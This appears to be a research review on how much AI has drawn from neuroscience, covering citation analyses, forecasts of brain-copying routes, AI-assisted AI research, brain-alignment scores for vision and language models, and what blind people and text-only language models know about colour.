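These three cases might be unusual, but citation analysis can cover many more papers. Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, analysed citations between the two fields in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He concluded that the connection is real and gaining momentum, but "narrow and tool-heavy". Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte thinks AI's recent achievements "owe neuroscience surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles". Convolutional networks and temporal-difference learning fit this pattern, since both drew on research that was already well established.

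Two commentaries listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page dispute how much the analysis shows. The first argues that citations may underestimate neuroscience's influence and suggests tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. The argument has some merit, since people can apply what they learned in a laboratory without citing anyone, and researchers often stop citing an idea once everybody knows it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, did study experimental psychology, and Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. But a researcher's training may have had nothing to do with a particular invention, so tracing careers could easily overestimate the influence.

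The second commentary argues that the rising number of neuro-inspired AI papers is a substantial footprint, and that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. But the number of papers can rise while their share of the field stays small or even shrinks. If neuro-inspired papers doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 while all AI papers grew from 10,000 to 100,000, their share would fall from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Some of the parallels may also be cases of convergence rather than copying. For example, AI and dopamine cells both use prediction errors, which might suggest that engineers copied the cells, but the algorithm came before the discovery about the cells.

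The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) interviews David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. It describes a similar divergence, with neuroscience and AI growing apart from common roots. In the short term AI may help neuroscience rather than the reverse, but in the long term neuroscience "may still unveil secrets for AI". The brain could therefore matter more to future systems than it did to current ones.

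### Building without understanding

Working out how intelligence operates could have led engineers to stop copying the brain, and Yudkowsky thought they would need some such theory. His December 2008 post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, also a chapter in a book of his debate with Hanson about AI, describes a conversation with someone who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replied, "If you don't know how your AI works, that is not good."

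He also compared AI to flight, arguing that building a flying machine is hard for someone who knows only that birds somehow fly, so an inventor needs the concept of lift to see how something unlike a bird could fly. A summary that the forum user MinibearRex reposted for discussion calls trying to create an intelligence without understanding intelligence "a common failure mode" and says that real progress requires truly understanding the thing one is trying to make. A commenter objected that machine learning already produced algorithms that worked well even though people did not understand them.

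The post did badly as a forecast, but readers have since disagreed about whether it was one. Some read it as a confident prediction that larger neural networks would not produce intelligence without a deep theory. They point to its comparison with flight and its list of proposals that the author thought let people believe they could build AI without understanding it. One of those proposals was to run the most advanced neural network algorithms on powerful computers.

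Others think Yudkowsky meant that a superficial resemblance to the brain is no reason to expect a network to be intelligent. On this reading, he could have believed that neural networks would work while thinking that most people who expected this had poor reasons. They also note that when the other person praised neural networks for solving problems, Yudkowsky didn't deny that they could. He said it was bad not to know how they did it, which may have been a point about safety.

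The first reading better fits the tone of Yudkowsky's post, although the second is right about his narrower argument. He has since admitted that his scepticism about neural networks was a mistake. Yet in his own list he made an exception for two methods, duplicating a human brain and evolving an AI by natural selection, which he accepted would work without understanding, given enough time and resources. Training a network resembles evolution in that both are automatic searches that keep changes that improve results. If a blind search can succeed, the main question is how much time and computing power it needs, and backpropagation turned out to need an amount that developers could supply.

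The history of flight doesn't clearly support his comparison either. The Montgolfier brothers flew a hot-air balloon in 1783, although they thought that smoke, rather than heat, lifted it. They had seen things rise above fires, and they could build, test and try again. The Wright brothers did use measurements of lift, but they also got an idea for keeping an aeroplane level from the way birds twist their wings.

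AI's builders understood backpropagation exactly, and they knew from experiments how prediction errors fall as models and datasets grow. But they had no account of what a trained model would do with its weights. Turing predicted in 1950 that a learning machine's teachers would be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, and his prediction fits this situation better than Yudkowsky's post does.

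In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision held themselves back by trying to build in their own knowledge of the subject. General methods that used more computing power eventually beat that approach. But his examples don't show that understanding never helps, because they concern problems with clear measures of success, and people still designed the search and learning methods.

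### Forecasts of a brain-copying route

Several well-known forecasters expected people to reach general AI by studying or copying the brain in great detail. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and expected much of their design to come from reverse-engineering the brain. His date now looks quite good, since language models were holding fluent conversations by then, but their developers built them without reverse-engineering a brain.

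The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that it was possible to build a detailed model of a human brain within ten years. He later helped launch the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023. It produced brain atlases and computing tools, but no working simulation of a whole human brain. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, expected the first machines with human-level intelligence to be brain emulations, software copies of particular people's brains. He thought they would arrive within about a century. His forecast could still come true, but only if today's AI systems don't count as having human-level intelligence.

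Copying a brain would require a map of its wiring. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. Even a complete map would not be enough, because a copy would also need the strength and behaviour of each connection.

Neuroscientists have also had mixed results forecasting their own field. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, reviewed a 2014 book of essays, many by people who planned or ran large brain-research projects. He thinks researchers did well when they identified a valuable new capability, even if their intended method for achieving it failed. But he concludes that "we are very bad at predicting exponential technology". He also says that advances in AI contributed a lot to better atlases, tools and models of the brain.

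The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025), a report by a leading scientific society for AI, includes a survey with 475 respondents, most of them academics. About 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. They answered before the major results of 2026, so the figure may no longer represent expert opinion. It is also weak evidence about whether general AI will resemble the brain, because someone who thinks that scaling is not enough might expect the missing part to come from neuroscience, from mathematics or from more trial and error.

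### What these methods have produced

Mathematics gives a good idea of how far systems built this way have come. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns problems where finding the best solution takes too long, so people settle for a good one.

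One such problem is to split a network's members into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. A standard method always achieves at least about 88 per cent of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that reliably doing even slightly better is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

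These results count against the idea that a system needs a brain-like design to do original work in mathematics. They don't show that such a system has every ability a capable human has. Mathematicians can study the proof line by line, and Lean can check it, even if nobody can say what happened inside the model as it found the construction.

### Whether an opaque system can improve AI

An AI that nobody understands, including the AI itself, could still help build better AI, because improving a network doesn't require understanding how it works. Training improves a network's weights without anyone knowing what each weight does. Much of the rest of AI development doesn't involve reading the weights either. People write learning algorithms, prepare data and design chips, and a model that can write code can help with all of these.

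In 2025, Google DeepMind reported a small but clear example, a system called AlphaEvolve that uses the company's language model, Gemini, to suggest changes to a program. Automatic tests score each new version, and the system uses the best ones as starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to organise a calculation used in training Gemini models so that it ran 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. The method needs a reliable test of whether a change helps, but nobody has to explain how Gemini came up with the change.

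AI's overall effect on the pace of AI research is harder to measure. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could speed up other developers.

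Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International later reported, in "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026), that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's part in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

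The two companies' findings may not conflict, because the companies used different measures and may use AI differently. Writing code is also only one part of research, so faster coding may not do much for overall progress if experiments have to wait for scarce chips or people have to check most of the changes. The size of the speed-up across the industry remains uncertain. But even the lower figures refute the claim that an opaque system can't improve AI at all, and none of the companies had to solve the problem of opacity first.

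### From past systems to future ones

A historical record can refute a claim that something is impossible, because one success is enough. It is a much weaker guide to what engineers will do next. In 2005, most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks, and an observer might reasonably have predicted that general AI would not use them. The ideas that later succeeded were already in print, but the data and chips needed to make them work were not yet available.

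In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that an idea sometimes wins because it suits the hardware of its time, not because it is better than the alternatives. Transformers suit graphics chips, and companies have spent heavily on both. Neuromorphic designs, which are more brain-like, have received far less money and been tried far less often, so their lack of comparable success is weak evidence of what they could do with similar investment.

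How much we can learn about general AI from this record also depends on whether the systems of 2026 count as general AI. If they do, the claim that general AI must copy the brain's learning rules is already false. If they don't, AI's remaining weaknesses may still support that claim, although people have made similar arguments about earlier abilities that AI then acquired by other means.

Even a reliable pattern in how people have built AI might not last if AI takes over more of the research. AI could test designs no person would have thought of, or search the whole neuroscience literature for ideas people overlooked. It could also put more effort into explaining models. Developers have so far spent much more on making models capable than on understanding them, so the long history of unexplained models is weak evidence that nobody can explain them.

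## Measured comparisons between brains and artificial networks

Engineers borrowed little of the brain's detailed design, but their networks could still resemble it. Since about 2014, neuroscientists have measured the resemblance. They record brain activity while a person or animal looks at pictures or reads sentences, then run the same material through a network and test how well its internal activity predicts the recordings. They call the result brain alignment, or a brain score.

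### How the score works

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) applied the standard method to more than 600 vision models and eight sets of recordings. The recordings came from electrodes in monkeys' brains and from fMRI, EEG and MEG in people. fMRI tracks blood flow, while EEG and MEG detect electrical and magnetic signals outside the head.

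A small example uses one unit of a network to predict one nerve cell:

1. Three training images produce activity of 0, 2 and 4 in the unit, and the cell fires 11, 18 and 31 times. The best-fitting straight line is 10 + 5 × activity.
2. Four new images produce activity of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the line predicts that the cell will fire 15, 20, 25 and 30 times.
3. The cell actually fires 20, 15, 30 and 25 times. The correlation between prediction and recording is 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.
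4. Cells are noisy and respond a little differently each time an image appears. If the responses to two showings of the same images correlate at 0.64, even a perfect model could only reach √0.64 = 0.8. This limit is the noise ceiling, and the final score is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

Some studies instead report the share of "explainable variance", which is the square of this score. A score of 0.75 therefore corresponds to 56 per cent.

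Studies predict brain activity from a weighted sum of the activity of thousands of artificial units. There are often more weights to fit than pictures or sentences, so the fitted weights could match the training data perfectly and still fail to predict responses to new items. Researchers guard against this by penalising large weights and by scoring predictions only on items they didn't use for fitting.

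The score also depends on how many brain recordings are used to fit the map. Gokce and colleagues found that adding recordings raised scores more than anything else they varied. Their curves for four of the datasets would reach a perfect score with enough recordings, though that is a long extrapolation. A low score may therefore reflect too few recordings rather than a network that is unlike a brain.

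### Vision

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, where many cells respond to whole objects. Their best network predicted just under half of the explainable variance in the cells' responses, although they had optimised it to recognise objects and not to match a brain. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict the responses better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) write in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the result raised hopes that engineers would uncover the principles of biological vision as a by-product of building better AI.

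But untrained networks also score quite well. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, report that the best networks of the time explained about 60 per cent of the variance in IT, while much worse ones explained only 5 per cent less. In human brain scans, the gap between trained networks and networks with random weights was about 5 to 10 per cent for most visual areas. They add that the landmark studies used untrained networks. Yamins and colleagues mostly searched for architectures that worked well, rather than training the weights by backpropagation.

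Some of the match must therefore come from the architecture or from the flexibility of the linear map. These networks have layers of small local detectors, a design that goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats, so engineers built some of the resemblance into them.

#### Better vision models stopped becoming more brain-like

Linsley and colleagues found that alignment with IT rose with accuracy until networks could correctly label about 70 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, then fell as accuracy increased further. They also compared hundreds of models with a second set of recordings. Of these models, 111 recognised objects as well as people do and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

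Researchers asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the pixels that most influenced each network. The network that matched people best accounted for about half of the variation in their choices. More accurate networks matched people less well, because they relied more on backgrounds and even watermarks.

Gokce and colleagues found a plateau rather than a decline. They fitted their scores with a curve of roughly this form:

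score = *E* − *A* / *X*^*α*

*X* is the amount of training data or computing power, *E* is the plateau, and *A* and *α* set how quickly the score approaches it. This curve can flatten but can't turn downwards, so it would not reveal a decline. However, when they compared models by accuracy, the most accurate ones had similar scores, with no decline. The two groups used different models and recordings, and neither found that alignment keeps rising with capability.

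Networks can also come to behave more like people without becoming more like brains internally. Gokce and Schrimpf's earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), found that as models grew, their behaviour kept getting closer to that of primates even after their alignment with brain recordings had levelled off.

The 2026 study also tested whether a brain-like architecture helps. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections inspired by the visual system, scored well after very little training, while vision transformers scored poorly. With more training, the gap narrowed and some transformers overtook CORnet-S, so data could make up for the lack of a brain-like design.

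### Language

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues applied the method to language in 2021, using 43 models and three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL, trained only to predict the next token, scored highest and reached 100 per cent of the explainable variance on one dataset. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain's language system may also be organised around predicting the next word. Untrained transformers also scored surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the architecture itself is brain-like.

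*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same three datasets and found much simpler explanations for the earlier results. In the main dataset, people read short passages in an fMRI scanner. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before choosing which ones to hold back for testing, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both the training set and the test set. Brain activity changes slowly, so scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. Feghhi and colleagues built a model that used only information about which scans were close together, with no information about language, and it predicted brain activity in the shuffled data better than GPT-2 XL did.

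When they held back whole passages instead, a sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for 98 per cent of the untrained network's success in one experiment and all of it in the other. An untrained transformer happens to encode both. Its first layer tends to push activity slightly above zero, so the activity summed over all tokens is larger for a longer sentence. The network also tags each token with its position before any training.

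The trained network did only slightly better. Length, position and a vector for each word that stayed the same in every context accounted for 81 per cent of its success in one experiment and 90 per cent in the other. In a second dataset, recorded from electrodes on the brain's surface, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82 per cent of the network's success. In the third dataset, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance.

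A match that comes mostly from word meaning is real, since word meaning is part of language, but it is poor evidence that brains predict the next word or do anything like self-attention, because a list of word vectors does neither. Feghhi and colleagues accept that context might explain more in richer recordings. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) is a partial reply to them. It reports scores with positional information removed, and compares ordinary language models with three similar transformers trained on other kinds of data. It concludes that the match is specific to human language.

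#### Whether larger language models match the brain better

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more similar to the brain. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 models with fMRI recordings and found that similarity increased with model size and with the amount of training data. But *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion weights predicted brain activity as well as those with 7 to 14 billion, although models with 1 billion did worse. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites work by Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues in which models came close to the maximum score after training on 100 million words, about as many as a 12-year-old has encountered.

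Larger models also have an unfair advantage because they represent each word with more numbers, which gives the linear map more inputs. *Vectors from Larger Language Models* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size, up to 66 billion weights. After the correction, larger models predicted fMRI recordings and reading times worse than smaller ones.

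The match may have levelled off because the recordings cover only part of what a language model does. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found that the brain's language network corresponds more closely to a model's grasp of the formal side of language, such as grammar, than to its ability to use language for reasoning or world knowledge. Models may master grammar early in training and then develop abilities that, in people, depend on other parts of the brain. They also found that even the best language scores left room for improvement, so the plateau does not mean the match is complete.

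### Grid cells

Rats have grid cells, each of which fires when the animal reaches any point on a regular triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to work out a simulated rat's position from its speed and turns. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units developed similar grids. Nobody had designed the grids, and the resemblance was visible in single units without fitting a mapping between the network and brain recordings. A simulated agent that used the network could take shortcuts. This looked like strong evidence that the demands of navigation lead brains and machines to the same solution.

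In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of networks to track position, varying the design. Most learned to do so accurately, but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended on how the researchers had encoded the right answers. The networks learned to output the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds to one location, rather than coordinates. Grids appeared reliably only when each simulated cell had a ring of inhibition around its preferred location, which Schaeffer and colleagues considered unrealistic. The spacing of the grids also depended on a setting the researchers chose.

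Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had published a theory of why grids emerge, replied that grids are robust under the conditions the theory specifies. That may be right, but the reply concerns whether such networks explain why rats have grid cells. Most of the networks tracked position well without grids, and that result matters more to the claim that general AI must copy the brain.

### Whether all capable networks converge

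In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader convergence, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They suggested that as networks become more capable, their internal representations approach a single statistical model of reality, even if one network trains on pictures and another on text. They also speculated that the brain's visual representations are another example of this convergence. If so, general AI would represent the world as people do, even if no one intended it to.

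Huh and colleagues used pictures and their captions to test whether vision networks and language models represent the world alike. A vision network turns each picture into a vector, and a language model does the same with each caption. If the two represent the world alike, pictures whose vectors are close together should have captions whose vectors are close together. The researchers found that this similarity was greater for more capable language models.

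*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways in which network size alone can raise similarity scores. Some measures give unrelated data a positive score when the vectors are long and the examples are few. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks require 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks require 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck.

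To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the analysis many times, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. They did this for 204 pairs of models with 1,024 pictures and captions. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard measure of overall layout, but stayed at about 0.85 for a measure that checks only whether an item has the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks.

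More capable networks are more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. In the same way, two hand-drawn maps of a town might both put the bakery beside the post office but differ on every distance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that tests of convergence give different results because they use different criteria for a match.

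The remaining agreement might come from the structure of the world, as Huh and colleagues proposed. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so it might also come from what people notice and choose to record. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that similar structures in different models are not enough to show that the models represent the same reality.

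#### Where networks and brains differ

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) accepts that convergence is the normal result of training on rich data, but in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* he lists several ways brains and networks differ. Vision networks still explain only about half of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, much as they did ten years ago, and he sees no sign that more data will close the gap.

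He also describes a test by Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar that reverses the usual method and predicts the network's units from the brain. This is harder than predicting the brain from the network, which suggests that the network contains many features the brain lacks. The usual score can't detect these extra features. A network that contained everything in the brain plus a million irrelevant features could still score perfectly, because the map from network to brain can give the irrelevant ones a weight of zero.

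Other researchers have found that brains and networks share a small number of important dimensions. Mineault thinks both results can be true, because the shared dimensions account for most of the variation and each extra one accounts for little. Networks trained to resist tiny, misleading changes to an image have fewer features that the brain's activity can't predict, which suggests that some of the extra dimensions are fragile shortcuts.

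### Do models that predict the brain explain it?

Some teams now train networks directly on brain recordings. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several groups are spending tens of millions of dollars on such "foundation models", and that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink have released or begun building them this year. In November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton over whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body.

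Supporters point out that a good model allows many more experiments than an animal does. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex that can predict responses to kinds of images it was not trained on. Andreas Tolias, the senior author, proposes running experiments on the model first, then testing the most promising ones in a real brain. Researchers can also read every weight and the activity of every unit in a network, which they can't do in an animal.

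Sceptics answer that a model can predict something without explaining it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* argues that a scientific theory compresses a lot of data into something people can teach and apply to new problems, and that AI models have not yet learned to do this. It cites work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets. The transformer predicted the orbits very well, but when they adapted it to predict the forces between the bodies, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

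The sceptics are right that a perfect digital copy of a brain would not by itself explain the brain. Like other trained models, it would work in ways its makers could not explain, but it would be far easier to experiment on than a brain. Whether it led to an explanation would depend on how well researchers can interpret trained networks.

Good predictions can also conceal differences between models. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. When researchers used each model to design images meant to make a monkey's nerve cells fire at chosen rates, some models' images worked better than others'. This is a harder test because a model that relies on an accidental correlation between two things will fail when the experimenter changes only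 one of them.

The disagreement about bodies is partly about what the recordings leave out. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that models of the brain need to include feedback, the mechanics of the body and the brain's modular organisation. An animal that turns its head changes what it sees next, but in most of the studies behind brain scores, the subject hardly moves while viewing still pictures or reading text. A high score on such data therefore doesn't show how the brain controls a body.

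### The levels of resemblance a score can detect

Marr's cash register illustrates which kinds of resemblance a brain score measures. Suppose one machine adds in decimal and another in binary, and a researcher tries to predict the running total from a weighted sum of each machine's digits. When the total is 13, the decimal machine holds 1 and 3, which give the total with weights of 10 and 1. The binary machine holds 1, 1, 0 and 1, which give the total with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Both machines get a perfect score, though they represent numbers differently and carry at different points.

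The score therefore detects shared information that a weighted sum can extract. It provides evidence about representations, which are part of Marr's middle level, but little about the steps that produce them and almost none about learning rules or physical parts. Gokce and colleagues acknowledge that better prediction alone does not show that two systems share a mechanism.

Timing can provide some evidence about whether language models and brains process language in similar steps. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 language models with brain signals from people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Early layers tended to match early brain responses, and later layers matched later ones, especially in larger models with more context. Both transformers and networks that read one word at a time showed this order,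 so it doesn't depend on one architecture. But two systems can go through similar stages in the same order and still get from one stage to the next in different ways.

Even a perfect match between a network and a brain would not show that intelligence requires the resemblance. To show that, researchers would have to find that networks without it fail. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) comes closest to such an experiment. It trained language models to lose their alignment with brain recordings while trying to preserve their ability to predict text. These models did worse on tests of language than comparison models that kept their alignment. But brain recordings contain information about the words a person is reading, so removing everything that predicts the recordings may also remove information that any language user needs. The experiment supports the claim that a model needs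 some of the same information as a brain, which is much weaker than the claim that it needs the brain's design.

Gokce and colleagues trained vision models to match brain recordings more closely. For one small transformer, the average brain score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at recognising objects fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. The four other networks they tested this way also became slightly more brain-like and slightly less accurate.

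## Tests of what can be learned without a sense

Philosophers used blindness to test theories of knowledge long before anyone ran experiments. John Locke argued that a person born blind could learn to call marigolds yellow and still think that "yellow" meant their texture. Psychologists have since studied what people born blind know about colour, and AI researchers have begun to ask the same about language models that learn only from text. Both kinds of study show how much other people's words can make up for a missing sense.

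### What people born blind know about appearance

Locke underestimated what blind people can learn about colour. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that colours belong to physical objects and that only eyes can detect them. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018), Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found that people blind since early life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

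The colours of particular things are harder to learn. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults, with 35 more sighted people online for comparison. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile. The correlation between the blind and sighted groups was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

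If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, one would expect the opposite result, because colour is the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles with a word or two, such as "black and white", and mostly chose the same words. Their descriptions of shape were long and varied.

Kim and colleagues think blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Almost all the blind and sighted participants said that pigeons have feathers, which follows from their being birds. But half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 30 per cent said the same of elephants, as one might guess of land mammals. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe and most sighted ones chose the parrot. Inference sometimes worked better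 than sight. More than half of the blind participants said, correctly, that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said they have skin. The scales are too fine to see easily.

Colour is hard to infer in this way, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. The gap could also have other explanations. The experiment can't rule out Locke's view that a blind person could understand a description of a shape because they had felt shapes. People may also seldom mention colours that they assume everyone knows.

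A later study by Judy Kim and another team tested knowledge of colour facts separately from understanding of how colour works. According to *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), only half of the 20 blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all of the 19 sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour and two books to differ. They also made similar predictions about invented objects from an imaginary island, which nobody could have seen or read about. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, notes that some blind participants mistakenly thought polar bears were black, though the skin under their fur is. They reasoned, sensibly, that being black helped the bears absorb heat.

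#### What brain imaging adds

Two people could give the same answers while their brains handled the concepts quite differently. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports brain scans of 21 people born blind and 22 sighted people, taken while they judged how similar pairs of words were. The two groups disagreed most about birds. Even so, in the blind participants, a network of brain areas that handles the meanings of nouns responded distinctively to the names of living things. This result counts against theories that the specialisation comes from seeing animals.

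The brain seems to track whether a person has experienced something directly. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes work by Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues, who compared blind people's responses to words such as "rainbow", "freedom" and "rain". A blind person can feel and hear rain but has no sensory access to a rainbow. The response to "rainbow" differed from the response to "rain", but also from the response to "freedom", so the blind people were not treating "rainbow" as just another abstract word.

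#### Why blind people are not minds without senses

People born blind use what they learn from hearing, touch, smell and moving around. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a 2025 study, blind and sighted people tried to convey words by silent gestures. Blind people gestured relatively less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big or remote to handle, but not for objects that people pick up and use. Blind people also have brains that evolved in animals that could see, which may have given them some of the structure that sight would otherwise provide.

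So these studies, like Helen Keller's case, reveal little about Chalmers's pure thinker, which has never had any senses. A text-only language model comes closer, since it has no eyes, ears or skin, but it is trained on far more text than any person could read.

### How text can match the structure of colour space

A small invented example shows how text could teach a model something about how colours look. Suppose a model reads eight sentences about each of four colours, and every sentence also mentions either fire or a leaf. Fire appears in all eight sentences about red, six about orange, four about yellow and none about green. The model can measure how much two colour words differ by subtracting one word's fire count from the other's.

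Designers often place colours on a wheel, with red at 0 degrees, orange at 30, yellow at 60 and green at 120. The model has no information about the wheel, but its differences match the angles between the colours:

| Pair | Difference in "fire" sentences | Angle between the colours |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 30° |
| Orange and yellow | 2 | 30° |
| Red and yellow | 4 | 60° |
| Yellow and green | 4 | 60° |
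| Orange and green | 6 | 90° |
| Red and green | 8 | 120° |

Every angle is 15 times the difference in the text. The example's numbers are chosen to fit perfectly, but the general idea is realistic because similar colours tend to appear on similar things, so people mention them in similar contexts.

The match covers only how the colours relate to one another. If red were at 120 degrees, orange at 90, yellow at 60 and green at 0, all six angles between them would stay the same, so the counts can't show which arrangement is right. But once the model learns from two examples that red is at 0 degrees and yellow is at 60, it can work out that orange must be at 30 and green at 120. Harnad similarly argued that a learner needs to connect only some words directly to things and can learn the rest from definitions.

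In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether language models trained only on text represent colours in a way that matches human perception. They took 330 colour chips that English speakers had named and placed the colours in a space where distance roughly reflects how different two colours look to people. Then they compared those distances with the distances between the models' vectors for the colour words. The two sets of distances matched significantly better than chance, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

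In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested the second step, in which a few examples connect the whole structure to the world. They gave language models small grids of 0s, with a 1 marking an object's position, and labelled some of the grids with words such as "left". Then they tested whether the models could apply related words that were not in the examples, such as "right". They did the same with colours, written as red, green and blue values. The models ranged from 124 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. The smaller ones struggled, but GPT-3 could often extend the examples to new words.

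Because GPT-3 might have memorised colour codes from web pages, Patel and Pavlick also tested it with altered codes and directions. The model did much better when they rotated the whole space, which preserves the relations between the words, than when they shuffled the labels at random. This suggests it was using those relations. The experiments are old by the standards of AI and tested only narrow sets of words, but they refute the idea that text can teach a model nothing about how perceptible things are related.

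#### The same questions for blind people and GPT-4

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, but having many colours was useful for only one object in each pair.

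All three gave more colours to the objects for which colour was useful. On average, a sighted person's estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's at 0.59. The average correlation with GPT-4's estimates was about 0.5 for both blind and sighted people. The researchers also looked at how much the two objects in each pair differed. On this stricter measure, GPT-4 agreed with the blind group (0.60) but not significantly with the sighted one (0.23). This would fit with blind people and GPT-4 both relying on language while sighted people also remember what they have seen. With only 30 pairs, though, some of the gap could be due to chance.

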